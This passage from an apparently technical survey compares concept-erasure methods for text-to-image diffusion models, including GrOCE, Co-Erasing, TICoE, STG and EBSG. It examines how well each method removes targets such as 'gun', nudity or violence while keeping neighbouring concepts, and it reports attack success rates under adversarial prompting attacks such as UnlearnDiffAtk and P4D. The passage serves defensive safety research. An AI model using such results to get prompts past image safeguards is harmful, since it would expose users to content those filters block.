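
αᵢ = Σ e^(−γd) (fᵢ·x) x

where fᵢ is the token's embedding, x runs over the embeddings of the cluster, d is the number of links between the token and that concept, and γ = 0.8 gives distant concepts less influence. If the length of αᵢ is over 10, GrOCE deletes the token.

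GrOCE uses a vector calculation, but its edit only deletes words from the prompt. It then encodes the shortened prompt again, so the deleted words leave no trace in the end-of-text vectors. A prompt that suggests the target through harmless words may still get through.

With "Snoopy" as the target, GrOCE lowered the CLIP score from 28.63 to 16.92, compared with 20.14 for AdaVD. FID for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu was zero, so their images didn't change, as expected when GrOCE deletes nothing from a prompt. This shows that those characters lay outside the cluster, but it doesn't show whether GrOCE can protect a concept inside it. Without the clustering step, FID rose to 426.74.

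Han and colleagues treat the loss of concepts inside the cluster as a success. Their cluster for "bear" includes "grizzly" and "panda", and their examples for "monster" also erase a mummy and a zombie. This suits a user who wants all the related concepts erased. But the cluster has a fixed size, so GrOCE cannot stop earlier when some of the eight nearest concepts are permitted.

### The neighbour nobody listed

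The methods differ most in where their lists come from and in what protects a concept that isn't on them.

| Method | Source of the list | What happens to an unlisted neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| AGE | The 100 nearest text embeddings, then the concepts that training disturbs most | No direct protection, though a close anchor limits the damage |
| CRCE | A language model | Some protection if it resembles a listed concept |
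| SELECT | A language model, with scores from text models | No direct protection, though a sibling anchor may limit the damage |
| NLCE | Wikipedia titles, ranked by similarity of text and images | Keeps the directions it shares with listed neighbours |
| GrOCE | Similarity between tokens | Stays the same outside the cluster, but may disappear inside it |

If the target is "weapon", the protected list should include kitchen knives, axes and nail guns. The closest experiments erased "gun" and "knife", so we can only infer from the methods' rules how they would handle "weapon".

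SELECT would probably leave out the most important entries, such as knife and axe, because it requires siblings to exclude the target and both can be weapons. In the experiment on anchors, the siblings of "knife" were spoon, fork, scissors, hammer, screwdriver and wrench. These are useful as replacements, but protecting "spoon" does little to preserve kitchen knives.

NLCE could have the opposite problem, because the titles most similar to "weapon" are likely to include kinds of weapon, and the method has no step that separates these from permitted neighbours. Its list for "bluetick" includes "hound" and "scent hound", both categories that include the bluetick. AGE also searches by similarity and might choose a particular weapon as the anchor for "weapon". Its objective rules out anchors that produce the same prediction as the target, but two weapons, such as a rifle and a sword, can look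 very different.

GrOCE would probably put "gun" in the cluster, so "a carpenter with a nail gun" could become "a carpenter with a nail". Han and colleagues criticise AdaVD for failing to separate "weapon" from "tool", but their own method has no list of permitted tools.

CRCE fits the problem best, because it can erase "combat knife" and keep "kitchen knife". Its treatment of "bat" is an easier case, since the animal and the sports equipment look nothing alike. The two knives look much the same, so training would push very similar images in opposite directions. The language model would also have to include nail guns in its list of concepts to keep.

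Xue and colleagues' split between seen and unseen neighbours could test this if the unseen neighbours were of a different kind from the seen ones. For example, a developer could protect kitchen knives and axes while erasing "weapon", then count how often the edited model still draws a nail gun when prompted for one.

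## Using images where words do not mark the boundary

Word lists can leave out neighbours, such as the nail gun, and many of the ways to describe the target. In *Unlearn in Context* (first titled *A Concept is More Than a Word*), Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a keyword describes a visual concept poorly, because paraphrases, actions and surroundings can also convey it.

One test added random noise to the text embedding of "a photo of a church" and used the unedited model to generate images from the result. "Church" was still among a classifier's five best guesses for 91% of the images at a noise ratio of 0.3 and for 54% at 0.5. For "cassette player", the figures were 74% and 37%. Many vectors near the keyword's own therefore produce the concept, and an edit fitted to that one vector may miss the rest. Because the noise was random, the test doesn't show where the embeddings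 of real paraphrases lie.

The obvious answer is to train on more phrasings. Pham and colleagues tried this with ESD on five objects and found that it damaged other objects. If "a garbage truck in an alley" has to turn into a bare anchor, the alley disappears too. They therefore put the same context on both sides of the loss:

‖ε′(context + target) − ε(context + anchor)‖²

"Henry Cavill waving" might then become "a man waving", and only the identity differs.

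| Training prompts for ESD | Erased objects gone | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword only | 89.1% | 47.0% |
| Varied prompts, bare anchor | 98.7% | 35.0% |
| Varied prompts, anchor in the same context | 95.4% | 73.0% |

The idea worked less well with UCE. Full contexts caused too much forgetting, so the method mixes only 0.1% of the context phrases' vectors into the target's tokens and adds those phrases to the preserve set. After it erased ten celebrities, a vision-language model's resemblance score for them fell from 4.5 to 2.8 out of 100, but the score for other people also fell, from 31.4 to 24.4. A blend this small can hardly explain either change, and the extra preserved phrases are a likelier cause.

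### Co-Erasing: reference pictures during training

The methods above all describe the target concept in words. PURE instead describes it with attention activations, and *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) recovers an embedding for the harmful concept from example images. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses images directly in training.

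Their method, Co-Erasing, has the unedited model draw 200 pictures of the target. Each training step picks one, and an image encoder turns it into four vectors. Every cross-attention layer then adds two results:

Attention(Q, K, V) + Attention(Q, K′, V′)

The keys K and values V come from the prompt, and K′ and V′ come from the image. ESD's loss steers the model away from the prompt and image together. The image branch is used only during training, so generation takes no longer than before.

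A picture of a church may also contain trees, which the model should keep. Co-Erasing therefore refines the picture's vectors with the target's name:

softmax(image · wordᵀ / √d) · word

The queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the word. As written, the formula outputs a weighted average of the word's text vectors, and the image determines only the weights. So the refined input may contain much less visual information than the name "reference image" suggests.

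The next table shows what each addition did when the target was nudity. The attack is UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Description of the target in training | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 76.1% | 17.3 |
| Ten words | 29.7% | 17.8 |
| One word and unrefined pictures | 32.6% | 23.0 |
| One word and refined pictures | 17.0% | 18.8 |

The ASR fell from 58.5% with four words to 38.1% with seven and 29.7% with ten, while FID barely moved. These results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion well that adding words soon stops helping. Ten words also did better on both measures than one word with unrefined pictures. Refined pictures have the strongest coverage, but the comparison doesn't include ten words with refined pictures, which might do better still.

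Pictures generated by the model itself worked better than real photographs, which left an ASR of 33.9%, probably because the generated pictures show what the model associates with the word. The reference pictures also limit what can be erased. In some failures, parts of an erased object came back, and Li and colleagues suspect that the reference pictures had not shown those features.

### TICoE and the "gun" experiment

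*Beyond Text Prompts* argues that using reference images to erase a concept also makes the model avoid shapes, poses and settings that belong to other things. Its method, TICoE, changes both the text and the image side.

For the text, GPT-5 writes a bank of prompts for the target, and each training step draws a random blend of their embeddings:

e = Σ wᵢeᵢ, with w ~ Dirichlet(1/τ, …, 1/τ)

The Dirichlet distribution produces random weights that are never negative and add up to one. (The main text states that a high τ evens out the weights. In the formula it does the opposite, as the appendix correctly has it.)

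For the images, TICoE resizes the noisy latent z of a reference picture to full, three-quarter and half size. A small transformer processes all three versions together, and TICoE adds half of its full-size output back to z. Training then applies ESD's loss to the blended text and the new latent. The loss has no term for permitted concepts, so it doesn't directly train the model to preserve a concept such as a camera.

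The main experiment erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three numeric columns give the ASR for ordinary prompts and two kinds of attack. The last three show how often CLIP recognised other objects, chosen because they resemble guns in shape or context.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | FID | Phone | Camera | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 98.0% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
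| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 64% | 26% | 34.5 | 91.8% | 85.7% | 92.6% |
| SPM | 22% | 60% | 24% | 33.4 | 89.6% | 86.4% | 90.7% |
| UCE | 8% | 36% | 8% | 35.6 | 93.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| ESD | 2% | 20% | 47% | 31.8 | 79.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 10% | 15% | 35.9 | 53.1% | 39.7% | 55.6% |
| TICoE | 0% | 2% | 4% | 30.9 | 95.9% | 92.1% | 96.3% |

TICoE removed guns most completely and left cameras almost as recognisable as before, while Co-Erasing lost more than half of the cameras. The CLIP scores on COCO did not reflect this difference and were between 0.302 and 0.312 for every method. However, TICoE's lead over UCE on cameras is small. Most of the camera percentages are consistent with a test of 63 images, in which case the difference would be three images. At least one test prompt is also wrong, since a published example for "camera" describes a fashion portrait and does not mention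 a camera.

In a second comparison, every method used TICoE's prompt bank. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against UCE fell from 36% to 20%, but UCE's camera recognition also fell, from 87.3% to 39.7%. ESD's camera recognition dropped eight points, with no improvement in erasure. As in Pham and colleagues' test, using more phrasings for the target did more damage to other concepts. TICoE took 52 minutes to train, compared with 44 for ESD, 121 for Co-Erasing and two for UCE.

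The reason TICoE spares cameras is less clear. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38% of the time without the blends and 16% without the image features, so both help with erasure. But this test didn't measure camera recognition, so it can't show that the image features protect it. Camera recognition fell to 74.6% with 100 reference pictures instead of 200, and to 71.4% when TICoE added a quarter of the transformer's output instead of half. The default settings gave the best score each time, and the 92.1% score may partly reflect tuning on the same test.

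Phones, cameras and umbrellas are also easy cases, because none of them is a weapon or a tool. A drill, a water pistol or a nail gun would be much harder to keep. The paper's test on "tench" is a closer comparison, since goldfish are fish too. TICoE kept goldfish in 96.3% of images, compared with 75.9% for ESD and 59.6% for UCE.

### Do blends of weapons stay weapons?

*Beyond Text Prompts* claims that every blend of target prompts is a valid example of the target. This is plausible for "gun", because pistols and rifles have a lot in common, but more doubtful for "weapon", because a tool may lie halfway between "gun" and "sword", as in the earlier worked example.

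TICoE's sampling makes such midpoints common. With N prompts in the bank, the average squared distance between a blend and the bank's mean is that of the prompts themselves divided by N/τ + 1. With 30 prompts and the default τ of 0.7, the divisor is about 44, so a typical blend lies only 15% as far from the mean as a typical prompt does. If half the prompts were about guns and half about swords, guns would get between 35% and 65% of the weight in about 95% of blends. In the worked example, nearly all the training would take place near the tool rather than near either weapon.

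TICoE averages real embeddings position by position, so blending "a revolver on a table" with "an antique musket" mixes "revolver" with "antique". The result may not correspond to any sentence.

The paper's evidence is that the blends become more similar to the target word's embedding as the bank grows, levelling off at about 30 prompts. This similarity doesn't show what the model would draw from the blends. A better check would be to have the unedited model draw blends of guns, swords and clubs, and ask people what they see. If many of the pictures showed something harmless, using a separate bank for each kind of weapon would avoid the problem. TICoE did erase "church", "Van Gogh" and "cat" one after another, with an ASR of at most 6% for each at the end, although those three concepts have little in common.

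### Scoring the picture as it forms

Reference pictures show what the target usually looks like. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, look at the picture the model is actually making. At a given denoising step, their method (STG) predicts the finished image from the current latent x:

x̂ = (x + (1 − ᾱ) · s(x, c)) / √ᾱ

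Here c is the text embedding, s is the network's noise prediction in rescaled form, and ᾱ is a known number that falls towards 0 as the noise increases. A function g scores the safety of x̂, and STG moves the embedding in the direction that raises the score fastest:

c ← c + ρ∇g(x̂)

The gradient is with respect to c, and ρ sets the step size. STG acts only if the score crosses a threshold, so it can leave a safe picture unchanged even if the prompt contains a suspicious word.

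On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, the ASR was 92% for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 64% with SAFREE and 24% with SLD. STG lowered it to between 8% and 21%, depending on its settings. The unedited model took 4.0 seconds per image, SAFREE 5.8, and STG between 6.0 and 12.7. STG also needed 45 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 8, because it has to compute gradients through the image network. Half-precision arithmetic reduced the memory to 23 gigabytes and the time to between 3.5 and 8.8 seconds.

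NudeNet both guided the edits and scored the results in the main nudity tests, the same weakness as in Semantic Surgery's second pass. The violence tests are stronger evidence because CLIP guided the edits and GPT-4o scored the results. At the strongest of three settings, the ASR fell from 89% to 30% on FLUX, from 88% to 32% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 96% to 23% on SDXL. STG can also remove one artist's style while largely preserving similar ones. After STG removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o identified him in 30% of the images prompted for it, down from 100%, and identified other artists correctly in 85%, down from 89%.

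The boundary now depends on g. For nudity, g comes from a detector trained on labelled pictures. For violence, g is the CLIP similarity between the predicted image and a phrase about violence, so the boundary depends on words again. A score based on the phrase "a weapon" would probably penalise a kitchen knife as well. To keep the knife, a developer would need a classifier trained on pictures from both sides of the boundary.

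### Editing one part of the picture

STG changes the embedding for the whole image. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) introduces EBSG, which aims to change only the region that shows the unwanted concept. EBSG divides a broad concept such as "violence" into families, such as blood, weapon attacks and physical combat. Each family has keywords, example pictures and safe anchors.

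At each step, let d(p) be the difference between the noise predictions for a prompt p and for an empty prompt. EBSG starts to act when the cosine between d(user's prompt) and d(harmful concept) exceeds a threshold, and then stays on. To locate each family, it measures how strongly every image location attends to the family's keywords and to its example pictures, and turns each attention value A into a weight:

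M = sigmoid(10 · (A − β))

It keeps the larger of the two weights and assigns each location to the family that scores highest there. The new noise prediction is

ε̂ + s · Σ M ⊙ [d(safe anchor) − d(harmful family)]

where ε̂ is the ordinary guided prediction, s is the strength and the sum runs over the families.

The correction is only loosely restricted to a region. For nudity, β is 0.1 for the keywords, so a background location with zero attention to them still has a weight of 0.27 and receives more than a quarter of the full correction. Kil and colleagues show examples of the regions but do not measure their accuracy against hand-drawn outlines.

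The results are still strong. A vision-language model judged 74.2% of the unedited model's images from P4D prompts fully unsafe, compared with 21.2% for SAFREE and 2.6% for EBSG. On 60 of I2P's violence prompts, the figures were 61.7%, 25.0% and 5.0%. The judge could also label images as no longer showing anything relevant to the concept, an option most tests of erasure lack. EBSG did less well on this measure for illegal activity, where 15.0% of the images were fully unsafe but another 38.3% had lost the relevant content.

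For violence, the example pictures mattered more than the keywords. Removing the pictures lowered the share of images that the judge accepted as safe or only partly unsafe from 88.3% to 71.7%, while removing the keywords from the search for regions lowered it only to 86.7%. Across seven kinds of harm, removing either one lowered the share by about eight points.

All this makes generation take about 5.3 times as long as with the unedited model at 50 denoising steps. With ten steps, EBSG was at least as safe as the other methods that act during generation, which used 50, and ran about three times as fast.

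### The same knife in another scene

Images can show differences in appearance that words leave out. A nail gun and a pistol can both be called guns, but they look different, and a classifier can learn to tell them apart. An image can also show whether someone is cooking with a knife or threatening a person with it. STG could respond to that difference if its safety score reflected it.

EBSG's attention to regions could be a disadvantage here. Its safe anchors for a weapon attack include "handshake" and "friendly greeting", which are suitable replacements for a fight. But if a cooking scene triggered EBSG by mistake, the method would push the region around the chef's knife towards a handshake. Kil and colleagues check harmless prompts only with COCO captions, so they don't measure how often this happens.

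Some uses of an object are not visible in an image. A craft knife on a table looks the same whether its owner builds models or plans a robbery. This may not matter for a safeguard that covers only what the picture shows, but it does if the rule covers purpose, such as advertising weapons for sale. Even a visible setting doesn't decide what the rule should be. The "gun" prompts in *Beyond Text Prompts* include a revolver on display in a museum, and TICoE counts it as a target. A history teacher might want to keep that picture, and adding more reference images of revolvers would not show that preference.
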